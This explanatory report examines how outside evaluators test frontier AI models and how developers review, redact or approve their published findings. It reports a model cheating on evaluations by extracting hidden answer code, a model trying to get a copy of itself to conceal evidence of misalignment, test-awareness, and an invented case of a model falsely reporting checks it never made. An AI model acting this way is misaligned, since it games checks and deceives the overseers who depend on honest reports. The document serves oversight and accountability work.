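# Developer review of outside evaluators' reports on frontier AI models

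## How outside evaluators test a frontier model and how their findings reach the public

A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models of its time. Only a few developers build such models, among them OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. Before releasing a model, the developer runs its own tests for dangerous abilities, such as breaking into computer networks or helping someone make a biological weapon. Several developers also let outside evaluators, which are organizations they do not own, test their models or assess their safety practices. Testing a model before its public release is called pre-deployment evaluation.

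OpenAI and Anthropic have given different reasons for inviting outside evaluators. In *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025), OpenAI presented outside assessment as a protection against "self-confirmation", the tendency of a team that grades its own work to find what it expected. In *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), Anthropic wrote that it cannot publish everything that bears on safety, because some of it would help malicious actors and some is commercially sensitive. An evaluator can look at that material and report conclusions about it. This secrecy is why the public needs the evaluator, but it also makes the developer want a say in what the evaluator publishes.

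### The evaluators and what they test

- METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research), a nonprofit, measures what AI agents can do on a computer without human help. An agent is a model that acts through software tools over many steps. METR also studies whether developers are on track to lose control of their agents.
- Apollo Research tests for scheming, in which a model hides aims of its own, and for sandbagging, in which a model underperforms on purpose. With OpenAI's GPT-5.5 it set up a situation in which high scores might block the model's release. The model answered correctly anyway, but its reasoning showed clear signs of suspecting a test in 52% of the samples, according to OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026).
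- Transluce, a nonprofit laboratory, studies how models change their behavior with circumstances. In August 2026 its researchers reported that models answered more cautiously when they took the user for an AI company's employee. The effect was small on average, as Krywko noted in *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?* (2026).
- SecureBio tests for biological risk, among other means with a benchmark called the Virology Capabilities Test.
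- Irregular, a security company, tests how well models can attack computer systems.
- The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, tests hacking ability and the strength of safeguards. On GPT-5.5 its testers found one attack pattern that got past the safeguards across the malicious hacking requests that OpenAI had supplied.
- The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the American counterpart, tests for national-security risks such as cyberattacks and biological weapons.

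These organizations do not always run their own tests. OpenAI sorts its outside work into three forms. In an independent evaluation, the outside team applies its own methods and draws its own conclusions. In a methodology review, the developer runs the experiments and outsiders critique them. OpenAI chose this form for gpt-oss, a pair of models that anyone can download and retrain, because testing how dangerous a bad actor could make them took computing infrastructure that few organizations outside the large AI companies have. OpenAI changed its procedure in response to the reviewers' comments and published its reasons for the recommendations it rejected. The third form is expert probing. For GPT-5, OpenAI asked biology specialists to try their own scenarios and score how much the model would help a novice, then used those scores in its own assessment. The question of who controls an outside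 report comes up mostly with independent evaluations. It hardly comes up with expert probing, because the specialists' work is only one input to the developer's assessment.

Developer review also arises in a newer kind of work, in which evaluators assess a company's internal practice rather than one model before release. METR has reviewed several of Anthropic's risk reports, which are its published arguments about how dangerous its models are. METR's *Updates* also list two three-week exercises in 2026, one at Anthropic and one at OpenAI, in which staff attacked the systems that the companies use to monitor their own AI agents. In October 2026 Anthropic began giving a METR team access much like an employee's. Evaluators who work inside a developer on such terms are called embedded evaluators.

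### From confidentiality agreement to publication

In June 2026, METR (2026) published its evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol, then OpenAI's flagship model. This case illustrates the usual path of pre-deployment evaluations. OpenAI made the first decision that affected what the public would learn when it invited METR to evaluate the model.

METR next signed what it called a standard non-disclosure agreement, but did not publish the text. OpenAI had published excerpts from its contracts with evaluators in November 2025, as illustrations, so METR's wording may differ. In those excerpts, confidential information covers what the evaluator learns about OpenAI, the evaluator's own work product, and the terms of the agreement. An evaluator bound by that last item cannot disclose the terms without OpenAI's consent, which partly explains why so much of what is known about them comes from what developers have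 chosen to release.

Evaluators also take their own precautions. When a company gives METR an unreleased model, staff refer to it by an animal codename such as "playful-panda", and only the researchers on that evaluation may see what the model writes. METR's *How we protect confidential information* (2026) includes an excerpt from the staff policy that tells employees not to comment on AI companies using non-public information. Even confirming that METR lacks access to something counts as a slip, since a listener could work out by elimination what it does have access to. An agreement therefore affects what evaluators feel able to say in conversation as well as what they write in the report.

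The developer then gives the evaluator access to a checkpoint, a version of the model saved at some point in its training. For Sol, OpenAI gave METR the final checkpoint and a "railfree" version, which, judging by its name, lacked some of the usual safeguards. METR could also read the model's raw chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out before it answers. OpenAI also provided a guide to setting up its coding software for the tests and updated answers to a questionnaire about risk. An evaluator who sees only an early checkpoint may describe a model that differs from the one on sale, and an evaluator without the chain of thought may miss a model that underperforms on purpose. OpenAI stated in the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Survey Responses* (2025) that it supplied both early checkpoints and the final launch candidates for its earlier o3 model. The developer also decides how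 long the access lasts. Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* (2026) reported that testers sometimes get days instead of weeks.

METR then ran its tests. Its main measure is the time horizon, the length of task, counted in the hours a skilled person would need, at which the model succeeds half the time. Sol made this hard to measure, because it cheated more often than any public model that METR had tested with the same setup. In one task it extracted hidden source code that spelled out the expected answer. The estimate then depended on what METR did with the cheating:

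| Treatment of cheating attempts | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count them as failures (METR's standard method) | about 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard them | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count them as successes | over 270 hours | beyond the range METR's tasks can measure reliably |

METR did not consider any of these figures a robust measurement. It still concluded that Sol was not far ahead of other leading models and could not fully automate AI research. For this conclusion, it relied on the long-term trend in AI capabilities and on other benchmark scores, which OpenAI had shared with it.

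After the testing, the developer sees the findings before anyone else does. An evaluator may write a private report first. METR wrote one for each company in its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, an assessment of companies' internal practice, and then prepared a public version. OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to review and approve METR's post on Sol. METR had an informal understanding that they were checking for confidential material, and it reported changing no conclusion, takeaway or tone as a result. Agreements differ in whether they let the developer read a draft, remove facts from it or block its publication.

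The evaluator and the developer may both publish the findings, as with Sol. METR posted its summary on June 26, 2026, the same day that OpenAI released a first system card, the document in which a developer reports its own tests and safeguards. The developer may also publish alone, summarizing the evaluator's work in the system card. OpenAI told the Future of Life Institute that it reports evaluators' findings there "where possible and relevant", and OpenAI decides what is possible and relevant. The evaluator may publish alone, which happens mainly when it tests a model after release without the developer's help. It is also possible that neither publishes. Outsiders cannot count such cases, because confidentiality rules like METR's would keep secret even the fact that a test took place.

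Under OpenAI's published contract excerpts, a model's outputs are confidential if the model is not available to the general public on the day the evaluator proposes to publish. When METR's post on Sol appeared, only a small group of partners could use the model. OpenAI had started with a limited preview at the US government's request, according to its *GPT-5.6 Preview System Card* (2026). By the wording of the excerpts, Sol would still have counted as non-public that day. The definition of an unreleased model also covers individual versions and snapshots, so findings about a checkpoint that is never released could stay under the developer's control well after the launch.

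### Who pays, and why access depends on goodwill

OpenAI offers all of its outside evaluators payment in money, free use of its models, or both. Some decline, and the company states that no payment depends on the result. The outside groups that tested a February 2024 checkpoint for Google were also paid for their time, according to Google's report on Gemini 1.5 Pro, quoted in *AI companies aren't really using external evaluators*. Anthropic holds that an evaluator should own no equity in the company it evaluates.

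METR takes no payment for its evaluations. It relies on donations, refuses them from employees of frontier AI companies, and raised around $71 million in commitments in the six months to August 2026. It does accept free use of the companies' models, in amounts it calls significant, and uses them for research and engineering as well as evaluations.

An evaluator funded by donations instead of the developer still needs the developer's permission to test an unreleased model, because nobody else can supply it. An evaluator denied access before launch can test the public version afterwards, but by then people are using the model, and the evaluator usually cannot get the raw chain of thought or the versions with fewer safeguards.

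Developers choose whether to let outside evaluators test their models. Anthropic and other companies pledged to work with independent auditors or evaluators when they signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence in 2026, but this general pledge does not oblige any developer to invite a particular evaluator back. A promise of access also does not guarantee how much an evaluator will see. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said in September 2026 that outside researchers would get "employee level" access. In November the company signed agreements with four evaluators, and NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) described the resulting pilot as much more restrictive. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, agreed that the pilot fell short of the pledge but welcomed it because nobody was forcing OpenAI to do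 anything.

In its Frontier Risk Report, METR acknowledged that its work relies on strong working relationships with companies and that this had influenced the design of the exercise, which included what it called a "silent exit option" for participants. Developers can have this kind of influence without cutting anything from a report, and outsiders cannot measure how large it is.

### Early history and the status of the work

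METR began as ARC Evals, a team within the Alignment Research Center, a nonprofit. It tested OpenAI's GPT-4 and Anthropic's Claude before most of today's testing arrangements existed and published an account in March 2023. In Asterisk's *Crash Testing GPT-4*, the interviewee was asked when an evaluator might tell a company not to release a model and replied that the team was still working this out as it drafted standards. The threshold it had in mind then was whether a model could plausibly copy itself and keep going without human help if nobody tried to stop it. The team announced in September 2023 that it would leave its parent organization, and it took the name METR in December.

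METR's public list of model evaluations had 15 entries by September 2026. Twelve are labeled "partnership", and the other three, all on Chinese models, had no company involvement. METR says it does this work to understand what the models can do and to try out ways for outside evaluators and developers to work together.

That experimental purpose limits how much weight readers should give the results. In a footnote to the Sol evaluation, METR wrote that OpenAI would have had the legal right to block any conclusion about risk that depended on non-public information, so nobody should treat the evaluation as "robust formal oversight" on which the public could rely. METR still supported the arrangement. It thought it was reasonable for a developer to check a report for trade secrets, and it preferred to work out the mechanics of outside evaluation first, without the added friction of a formal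 oversight relationship.

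## Review, redaction, delay, approval and editorial control

A developer's "review" of an outside evaluator's report can be based on any of six rights, and a single agreement often includes more than one.

### Six rights, from weakest to strongest

Advance sight is the right to receive a report before it is published. This gives the developer time to prepare a response, but no right to change the text. METR sent the companies in its Frontier Risk Report a draft one week before publication and described this as "a notice rather than a request for approval".

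A right to comment on factual errors lets the developer tell the evaluator that something in the draft is wrong, and the evaluator decides whether to change it. Deciding what counts as a fact is difficult. The number of test runs is a fact, but whether a model "deceived" somebody is partly a matter of interpretation, and a developer may present a disagreement about interpretation as a correction. Developers who are given a draft in advance can easily end up commenting on it. During that week of notice, for example, METR made small edits for accuracy and added information in response to the companies' remarks.

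An agreement can limit redaction to a closed list of grounds, so that the developer may remove a passage only if it falls into a named category. *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), an open letter from the AI Evaluator Forum, proposes such a list: intellectual property, customers' sensitive information, individual privacy, security and public safety. With a list, the evaluator can object that a passage fits none of the categories. The list gives less protection if its categories are broad. For example, a developer could describe nearly any detail of how it trains a model as intellectual property.

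Redaction on open grounds lets the developer remove any information that is not already public. Anthropic had this right over METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Most of what an evaluator learns from inside access is non-public, so these grounds rule out very few redactions. Open grounds can also look like closed ones in a contract. According to Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*, OpenAI may request redactions of "intellectual property and other non-public information". Intellectual property alone would be a closed ground, but "other non-public information" extends the grounds to almost everything.

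A right of delay lets the developer postpone publication. Security researchers customarily give a software maker time to fix a flaw before they describe it in public, a practice known as responsible disclosure. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* uses the same term, listing "responsible disclosure periods" among the protocols for its pilots. Delay's place in this order is debatable. A two-week wait does less harm than losing half the evidence, but a delay holds back the entire report, including its conclusions, and an indefinite delay amounts to a refusal to allow publication.

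Approval is the right to refuse publication until the developer is satisfied with the text. A developer with this right does not need a separate right to edit, because it can say which changes it would require. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) stated that Anthropic could veto their review of company practice and could redact any part of it. Anthropic redacted nothing, and the reviewers kept their conclusions. Outsiders know this only because the reviewers were free to tell them.

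### Five questions that tell the rights apart

1. What can the developer change: a fact, the evidence, the wording, the conclusion or the whole report?
2. On what grounds?
3. Who has the last word?
4. May the evaluator say that something is missing?
5. How long can it take?

The answers to the first three identify the right:

| Right | What the developer can change | Grounds it needs | Who has the last word |
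|---|---|---|---|
| Advance sight | Nothing | None | The evaluator |
| Comment on factual errors | Facts, if the evaluator agrees | The statement is wrong | The evaluator |
| Redaction on a closed list | Evidence and details in the named categories | The passage fits a category | Whoever decides whether it fits |
| Redaction on open grounds | Anything that reveals non-public information | The information is not public | Usually the developer |
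| Delay | The date of the whole report | Varies with the agreement | The developer, until the period ends |
| Approval | Anything, including the conclusion | None | The developer |

Agreements that give developers the same right to redact can differ in what they let evaluators say about the redactions. An evaluator may be free to say only that the developer removed something, or also whether its findings depended on the missing material. METR was free to say both in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), which states that METR described every redaction important to its conclusions. After METR's evaluation of GPT-5, Sato, a METR employee, listed the kinds of material missing from the public version, such as longer extracts from the model's reasoning. An evaluator that has seen the full text can also judge the reasons for the redactions, as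 METR (2026) did when Anthropic published a redacted report on the risk of sabotage by its model Claude Opus 4.6. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) uses the term "meta-transparency" for permission to explain the conditions and limits of the evaluator's work, and describes OpenAI's agreement to it as an essential part of the pilot.

Even when an evaluator has the right to describe redactions, its report may not disclose all of them. METR noted that some of what Anthropic removed from the assessment of its AI research was hard to describe without revealing it. The evaluator also has to decide which removals to mention. Some colorful details that supported the main claims of the Frontier Risk Report were removed without notice to the reader. METR flagged only the removals it thought were relevant enough to its conclusions about risk, and acknowledged that this was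 a subjective judgment.

A developer that can redact a report without a deadline can also delay its publication, because the evaluator cannot publish until the developer has finished marking up the draft. A dispute can lengthen the wait. Transluce, for example, can take a disagreement over redactions from its contact at OpenAI to the company's executives, and then to a committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board. An appeal gives the evaluator a better chance of keeping a passage, but a finding about a new model loses value while the appeal runs.

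### An invented example: deception in 7 of 100 runs

In this invented example, an evaluator tests an unreleased model that does office work. The operator, the person who gives the model its tasks, asks it to check a batch of invoices and report back. In 7 of 100 runs, the model reports checks that it never made, and its chain of thought shows that it knew this. The draft report includes this count, two excerpts from the chain of thought, and the fact that the developer's monitoring software caught only two of the seven cases. The evaluator concludes that the model deceived its operator and should not work unsupervised.

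If the developer can read the report before publication but has no control over it, the public reads all of this. Readers can work out from the count that the true rate for this task is probably between about 3% and 14%. If the developer announces on the same day that it has retrained the model, readers can weigh that statement against the report.

Using the developer's right to comment on errors, its engineers show that in one of the seven runs a crashed program had sent the model a message that the checks were complete. The evaluator confirms this in the logs and publishes a count of 6, which is more accurate than the draft's. The engineers also argue that two more runs show confusion rather than deceit, but the evaluator disagrees and keeps them in the count.

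Suppose instead that the developer can redact only for reasons on a fixed list, which includes security. It removes the sentence about the monitoring software, arguing that an attacker could use it. The reader still learns that the model deceived its operator in 7 of 100 runs, but not that the software missed most of those cases. The developer's reason is respectable, but the cut removes what may be the most alarming fact in the report.

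If the permitted grounds for redaction are open-ended, the developer can remove much more, because nothing an unreleased model did in a private test is public. Suppose it removes the count, the quoted reasoning and the monitoring result. The reader then learns only that the model sometimes deceived its operator and should not work unsupervised. The redacted finding would read the same if the count had been 70. If the evaluator may describe the redactions, it can add that its conclusion rests on a count and transcripts it cannot show. Otherwise, a reader may think the evaluator had little evidence.

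A right of delay lets a developer postpone a report but not change it. If the developer asks for 90 days and releases the model on day 10, customers use the model for 80 days without knowing about a problem the evaluators found. By the time the full report is published, the developer may be selling a newer model and can call the finding out of date.

With a right of approval, the developer could withhold consent unless the evaluator replaces "deceived its operator" with "gave inaccurate status reports" and drops the advice about unsupervised work. If the evaluator accepts, readers see the correct count but are misled about what was counted. If the evaluator refuses, the report is not published, and a confidentiality agreement may prevent the evaluator from saying that it ran the test.

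### Two definitions of editorial control

Editorial control, narrowly defined, is power over a report's conclusions and wording. METR used the phrase this way when it announced the Frontier Risk Report, saying that the companies could approve which non-public evidence appeared "but had no editorial control". Transluce also claims editorial control over a report from which OpenAI can request redactions, and the open letter calls for evaluators to have "full editorial control" while allowing some redaction.

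The best argument for the narrow definition is that it protects the evaluator's honesty. An evaluator that controls its conclusions and wording never has to state something it does not believe. Readers of its redacted report know less than the evaluator, but they can take each remaining sentence as the evaluator's own view. If the developer has softened the conclusion, readers learn something false under the evaluator's name and usually have no way to notice. Evaluators can also meet this standard in practice. Developers will not share secrets with people who may publish them, so almost any inside access gives the developer some power to remove secrets from the report. If every such power counted as editorial control, the term would not distinguish removing a trade secret from removing a conclusion.

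The narrow definition works poorly for METR's assessment of AI research at Anthropic. METR freely shared its highest-level conclusions, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. By this definition, Anthropic had no editorial control. Yet according to METR, much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and readers who cannot see it cannot check the one METR chose. Selective redaction makes this problem worse. In the invented example, a developer could remove the failures of its monitoring software and leave in a reassuring result from another test. The report as a whole would then mislead readers, even though every remaining sentence was true and in the evaluator's own words.

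Open-ended grounds for blocking material also make it harder to separate evidence from conclusions, because a conclusion can itself reveal non-public information. A developer that can block such a conclusion, as OpenAI could in the Sol evaluation, has editorial control even in the narrow sense, though the contract may mention only confidentiality.

On the wide definition, editorial control is power over anything that changes what a reader can infer, including what evidence appears and what goes unsaid. The best support for this definition is Cotra's argument, in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (2026), for why readers need evidence. Nobody has a settled method for measuring whether powerful AI systems would try to undermine human control, so evaluators have to make judgment calls. Cotra, who works at METR, wants readers to be able to make those calls for themselves. Outsiders will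 generally have to trust that the evaluator is not lying, but they should not also have to trust its judgment on hard scientific questions. Published evidence also helps readers judge the evaluator, because a bare verdict from a careful investigator looks much like one from an investigator who is too friendly with the company.

This argument leads easily to the wide definition of editorial control, though Cotra was not defining the term. If readers need the evidence to accept or reject a conclusion, a developer that chooses which evidence they see has much of an editor's power, even if it doesn't change the conclusion.

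The definition should cover silence because readers can draw wrong conclusions from what a report leaves out. Transluce is not allowed to publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally, so if its report mentions no problem with those models, outsiders won't know whether it found one. Transluce announced this restriction in advance, which at least warns readers not to take the silence as good news. Without that warning, the restriction could mislead readers even if nobody had edited the report.

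The wide definition, which counts any power over what readers can infer as editorial control, is too broad. Context affects what readers infer, so SecureBio publishes its own report or statement beside the company's to keep its findings from being taken out of context. A developer that answers a report with a press release also affects what readers infer, but few people would call that editorial control. Limiting the definition to the report itself excludes the press release but leaves a harder case. Suppose an evaluator's draft quotes the steps a model gave for making a virus more dangerous. An expert could use the quotation to judge how serious the model's help was, but almost everyone would still want it removed. Under the wide definition, a developer that insists on this cut exercises editorial control just as much as one that hides an embarrassing count.

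Cotra accepts that protecting intellectual property makes complete transparency impossible. She notes that METR withheld its own prompts and code from its investigation of a security incident involving OpenAI and the AI company Hugging Face. A defender of the wide definition can reply that some editorial control is justified. But then saying that a developer had editorial control would no longer be a criticism, and readers would need another test to tell which cuts were justified.

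## Company approval of the whole report in METR's work on OpenAI models

At least four METR publications have needed OpenAI's approval, the strongest right a developer can hold over an outside report. Three are pre-deployment evaluations, of GPT-5 (August 2025), the coding model GPT-5.1-Codex-Max (November 2025) and GPT-5.6 Sol (June 2026). The fourth, from October 2025, reviews the method OpenAI used to test gpt-oss for misuse. METR disclosed the arrangement in a "note on independence" in each publication.

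### The notes and the contract language behind them

In the Codex-Max note, METR wrote that it had worked under a standard non-disclosure agreement and that, because OpenAI had shared sensitive information with it, the company's "comms and legal team required review and approval of this post". Seven months later, METR repeated the note word for word for Sol. In the shorter gpt-oss note, METR cited only the non-disclosure agreement as the source of the requirement. In the GPT-5 report, METR added that none of its other reports had needed approval. Those included its April 2025 report on OpenAI's o3, so the two had worked together for some time before the requirement appeared.

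The Codex-Max footnote matches the Sol one almost word for word. Both describe an informal understanding that OpenAI would check only for confidential material, although it had the legal right to block conclusions based on non-public information. In both cases METR remained free to publish any part of the evaluation that depended only on information that had since become public.

On November 19, 2025, the day METR's Codex-Max report came out, OpenAI stated in a post on external testing that it reviews and approves outside assessments "to ensure both confidentiality and factual accuracy". The understanding METR described did not include accuracy. Checking accuracy is reasonable, but it gives the developer an opening to argue about what a result means. OpenAI also listed Apollo Research's report on o1 and Irregular's assessment of GPT-5 as work published after this kind of review.

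The contract excerpts attached to the post are stricter than the post itself. An evaluator may use its own work for research and academic publication if the use is non-commercial and reveals no confidential information, and if OpenAI has approved the text in writing. An evaluator whose draft contains no confidential information would still need this approval, and the excerpts neither limit the grounds on which OpenAI may refuse nor set a deadline for its answer. The excerpts also cover cases in which OpenAI licenses the evaluator's work back to the evaluator, which implies that OpenAI owns the work under some contracts.

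Another, looser excerpt ends confidentiality after two years for everything except trade secrets, and it exempts noncommercial research on the public version of a model. OpenAI called the excerpts illustrative, and they may come from different agreements. METR's footnotes fit the looser wording better, since they describe a right to block only material that depended on non-public information. Neither excerpt stops OpenAI from refusing approval because a finding is embarrassing, but Apollo Research's November 2026 agreement does bar redactions made "simply because a finding is unfavorable", according to the terms Mowshowitz quoted.

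### The assurance checklist

The sensitive information came largely from answers to METR's assurance checklist, a set of questions first used with GPT-5. When a model fails a hard task in an outside test, it may lack the ability, it may have hidden the ability, or the tester may have lacked a tool needed to bring it out. Repeating the test cannot reliably distinguish these explanations. METR therefore used the checklist to question the developer, which knows how it trained the model and what its own staff have seen the model do.

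For Codex-Max, METR published the assumptions its assessment depended on, along with a summary of OpenAI's answers:

| What METR needed to assume | What OpenAI told METR |
|---|---|
| Training did not encourage the model to hide information or mislead the evaluation | OpenAI had not artificially suppressed relevant capabilities, and no direct training pressure taught the model to hide misaligned reasoning |
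| The model was not suddenly much better at underperforming on purpose or tampering with evidence | Its capabilities fitted the trend in training compute, and OpenAI had no particular reason to think its reasoning was harder to monitor than METR would assume |
| METR's results agreed with what OpenAI's researchers knew | OpenAI knew of no evidence directly contradicting the core results, and had shared any technique known to improve performance drastically |
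| The model had no unexpectedly easy way to sabotage safety or security work at OpenAI | OpenAI did not rely on it for critical safety functions, and some human oversight covered its access to security-critical ones |
| METR's ceiling on near-future capabilities was reasonable | OpenAI shared confidential information about this |

METR did not verify these answers independently and assumed for the assessment that they were true. The answers still had value because a company that gives a false answer to a specific written question takes a bigger risk than one that was never asked. METR wrote in its *Progress Report June-August 2025* (2025) that OpenAI's answers on GPT-5 had raised its confidence that its measurements were not misleading.

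The public conclusion in the last row of the table rests partly on undisclosed information. METR estimated how capable OpenAI's models could become in the six months after Codex-Max. It started from Codex-Max's time horizon, which it measured at 2 hours 42 minutes, with a 95% confidence interval from 75 minutes to 5 hours 50 minutes. It then resampled its data many times to get a range of growth rates for OpenAI's models. Since OpenAI might already have been using an equally capable model internally, METR dated the starting point 60 days earlier. It took the 97.5th percentile of the resulting projections as the worst case, which was 13 hours 25 minutes by April 2026. METR settled on a more cautious ceiling of 20 hours, which it still considered too low for a model to cause a catastrophe by automating AI research or by surviving on its own outside human control.

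METR chose the 60-day figure before OpenAI had told it anything on the subject. OpenAI then supplied confidential information that made METR more confident that the 20-hour ceiling was justified. Readers can follow the public calculation, but they cannot judge how strongly the confidential information supports it.

Because METR had wider access, OpenAI took tighter control of the report. An evaluator that only runs tests through a developer's ordinary interface learns what the model did. If the developer also answers questions about training methods and internal tools, the evaluator's conclusions can reveal those answers without stating them. For instance, if METR had sharply lowered its ceiling after a confidential briefing, a competitor might have guessed something about OpenAI's plans.

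That danger justifies letting OpenAI check for secrets, but approval of the whole post is a much larger power. A right to remove the confidential answers and any passage that reveals them would have given OpenAI most of the same protection. Evaluators will also probably need more inside information in the future. METR left sabotage of the developer's own work, apart from tampering with evidence, out of the Codex-Max assessment, partly because assessing it convincingly might require much deeper cooperation with the developer. If companies gain approval rights whenever they grant more access, they will find it easiest to stop the evaluations that rely most on inside information.

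### What OpenAI removed

For GPT-5, Sato listed three removals in a comment on the forum LessWrong: details and exact wording from the assurance checklist, some longer extracts from the model's reasoning, and some context about an interim report that METR had given OpenAI on August 1, six days before publication. Sato wrote that none of them affected METR's conclusions or tone, and that the review was reasonable for a public document that METR did not intend as formal oversight.

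Losing the checklist's wording is probably the most serious of the three for an outside reader, because the meaning of an assurance depends on its qualifiers. In the Codex-Max summary, OpenAI denied *direct* training pressure to hide reasoning, which leaves open the possibility of indirect pressure, and said it knew of no evidence that would *directly* contradict the results. A reader with the full answers could see whether OpenAI had explained these limits or left them vague. This loss is compatible with METR's statement that its conclusions did not change, because METR had read the original answers.

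The gpt-oss review contains a more revealing cut. METR made 17 recommendations on OpenAI's misuse experiments and marked six as urgent. OpenAI counted nine as adopted, but the totals in METR's table add up to eight. In one urgent recommendation, METR asked OpenAI to state clearly what would lead it to classify a model as "High" capability, the level at which OpenAI treats a model as seriously dangerous under its safety policy. The criteria mattered because the earlier o3 model had already beaten the expert baseline on three of OpenAI's four biology tests. The exception was ProtocolQA, a test involving errors in laboratory procedures, so a good deal seemed to depend on that score.

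OpenAI replied that it decided through "a holistic process" that weighed test results, threats and safeguards. When METR raised the matter again, the company said it had set thresholds for biology and chemistry in advance, but it did not reveal them, its reasons for them, or how it had set them. METR published this criticism. In its draft, METR had also noted differences between OpenAI's published paper on the experiments and an earlier version that the reviewers had seen. METR removed this at the request of OpenAI, which treats the content of unreleased drafts as confidential.

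OpenAI's reason was ordinary, since few organizations want reviewers to quote their drafts. But the cut removed evidence for the review's main remaining complaint. The earlier draft may have contained a clearer criterion that OpenAI later dropped, or the change may have been trivial. METR disclosed the edit in a footnote, so readers at least know that there was an earlier draft to compare. Without the footnote, METR's statement that the conclusions were unchanged would still have been true, but much less informative.

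OpenAI also influenced this review before METR began writing it by narrowing its scope, which reduces a developer's need to edit the result. OpenAI's guidelines allowed only recommendations that concerned catastrophic risk, dealt with drawing out dangerous capabilities or adding tests, and could be carried out in 14 business days with data OpenAI could obtain. An earlier version had also covered safeguards. METR did not evaluate whether releasing the model was a good idea.

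### Unwelcome findings that OpenAI approved

METR published several details under this arrangement that a protective communications department might have preferred to cut. In the Codex-Max report, METR disclosed that OpenAI had warned it on November 12 that the supposedly final checkpoint might have a bug, and that METR should ideally repeat its tests. METR sent OpenAI a preliminary report two days later. The published report also said that an automated monitor had flagged 27 of 385 runs for cheating, and that METR's staff had confirmed 14 of them. Counting these as successes would have raised the model's time horizon by about an hour, which would not have changed the conclusions.

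METR disclosed that Sol's cheating had made its main measurement of the model unreliable. In some submissions, Sol had included code designed to expose the hidden tests that would grade it. METR also described incidents inside OpenAI that the company had shared with it. Sol had tried to get another copy of itself to conceal evidence of misalignment, and it had attempted to deceive people or get around restrictions at a higher rate than before.

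OpenAI's decision to let METR publish the internal incidents is better evidence of its restraint than its approval of the cheating results. Once Sol went on general sale, METR could have rerun its tests and published the cheating without permission, so a refusal would have delayed publication and probably brought OpenAI bad publicity. The incidents came from OpenAI's own monitoring, and no outsider could have reproduced them. OpenAI could have kept them out of the post, but it allowed METR to include them. However, METR gave no figures for them, so readers learn that the rate of deception rose but not what it was.

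METR also interpreted the incidents in OpenAI's favor. Because the misbehavior was fairly overt and OpenAI had caught it, METR took it as a reassuring sign that the company would notice something worse. It credited OpenAI with widely monitoring its internal use of models and with not training against the chain of thought, since such training could teach a model to conceal its intentions. The argument is fair, and METR openly stated its weak point. A later model that appeared to misbehave less might only have learned to avoid detection, and an ordinary pre-deployment evaluation could not show whether it had.

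These cases show that OpenAI did not use its approval right to suppress everything embarrassing. They are much weaker evidence of what it would do with a finding that threatened a launch, because none of the three evaluations produced one. METR found that GPT-5 and Codex-Max posed little risk of the kinds it had studied, and that Sol fell short of the "Critical" level for self-improvement in OpenAI's safety policy. A company loses little by approving a report full of awkward details if the report supports its view that the model is not too dangerous. A stronger test would be whether OpenAI approved a report in which an evaluator concluded, partly from confidential evidence, that the company should not release a model.

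The public record might not show the result of such a test. To outsiders, a refusal would look the same as no evaluation. If METR softened its text to get approval, the report would look like the others. METR's footnotes are the main protection against such softening. They are credible because METR would have to publish a false statement to deny changing a conclusion it had changed. But they cover only changes that METR made in response to the review. An evaluator that expects an objection may leave a sentence out of the draft, perhaps without noticing. The Codex-Max and Sol footnotes also rule out only changes to conclusions, takeaways and tone, and any others METR "considered problematic". Unlike the gpt-oss footnote, they do not describe any edits METR found acceptable.

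### Anthropic's right to edit

METR works on different terms with Anthropic. METR (2026) published its evaluation of Claude Opus 5.5 on September 22, 2026, after 10 business days of access to the model. METR assessed whether AI was dramatically speeding up Anthropic's research, and did not try to check the company's compliance with its safety thresholds. METR drafted the summary, Anthropic then "had the opportunity to review and edit the text", and METR approved the final version, which appeared in Anthropic's system card.

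OpenAI could refuse to approve what METR wrote, while Anthropic could change the wording, subject to METR's approval. Anthropic's right gave it more control over the wording, and even the narrow definition of editorial control covers that. METR's sign-off guarded against misrepresentation, since no sentence was published as METR's without its consent. The sign-off is less useful to a reader who wants to know how METR would have put things by itself, because two parties negotiating a summary can easily agree on something blander than either would have written, without stating anything false.

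In METR's evaluations of Anthropic models, as with OpenAI and GPT-5, the developer's control over the report appears to have grown with the amount of information it supplied. When METR (2026) reported on Claude Mythos 5 in June, it had received little additional information about the model's capabilities, and it published no note about Anthropic's rights over the text. For Claude Mythos 5.1 in September, Anthropic supplied scores on 212 benchmarks, answers to a questionnaire and an interview with a member of its staff, and METR (2026) included the note about review and editing. The missing note in June does not prove that Anthropic had no such right then.

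Anthropic, like OpenAI, has had the power to approve or block an outside report. It had a veto over the October 2026 review of its risk report. For that review, Jurkovic and colleagues assessed company practice using only the internal version of the risk report. They had agreed to the work before Anthropic announced its new arrangements for independent evaluators, and they expected different terms in future.

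Those new arrangements did not immediately replace the old ones. On November 9, METR (2026) published a summary of its September 23 observations on Claude Mythos 5.2, which Anthropic had again been free to edit. Four days before publishing the summary, METR had released its longer assessment of AI research at Anthropic, which covered an early version of the same model and drew on far more internal information. Anthropic could redact that assessment but not rewrite it, and METR referred readers to it in the edited summary.

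## Company approval of non-public evidence only in METR's risk reviews

When a developer has a right to approve only non-public evidence, the developer can decide which of that evidence the evaluator may publish, but cannot refuse publication of the report or change the evaluator's conclusions. METR wrote its Frontier Risk Report of May 2026 on these terms. Three earlier METR reviews of Anthropic's risk reports worked in nearly the same way in practice, although Anthropic also held a veto over at least two of the reviews.

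In the three reviews, METR criticized Anthropic's written arguments about models that customers were already using. For the Frontier Risk Report, it assessed the risk from AI agents that four companies were running internally. None of this work was a pre-deployment evaluation.

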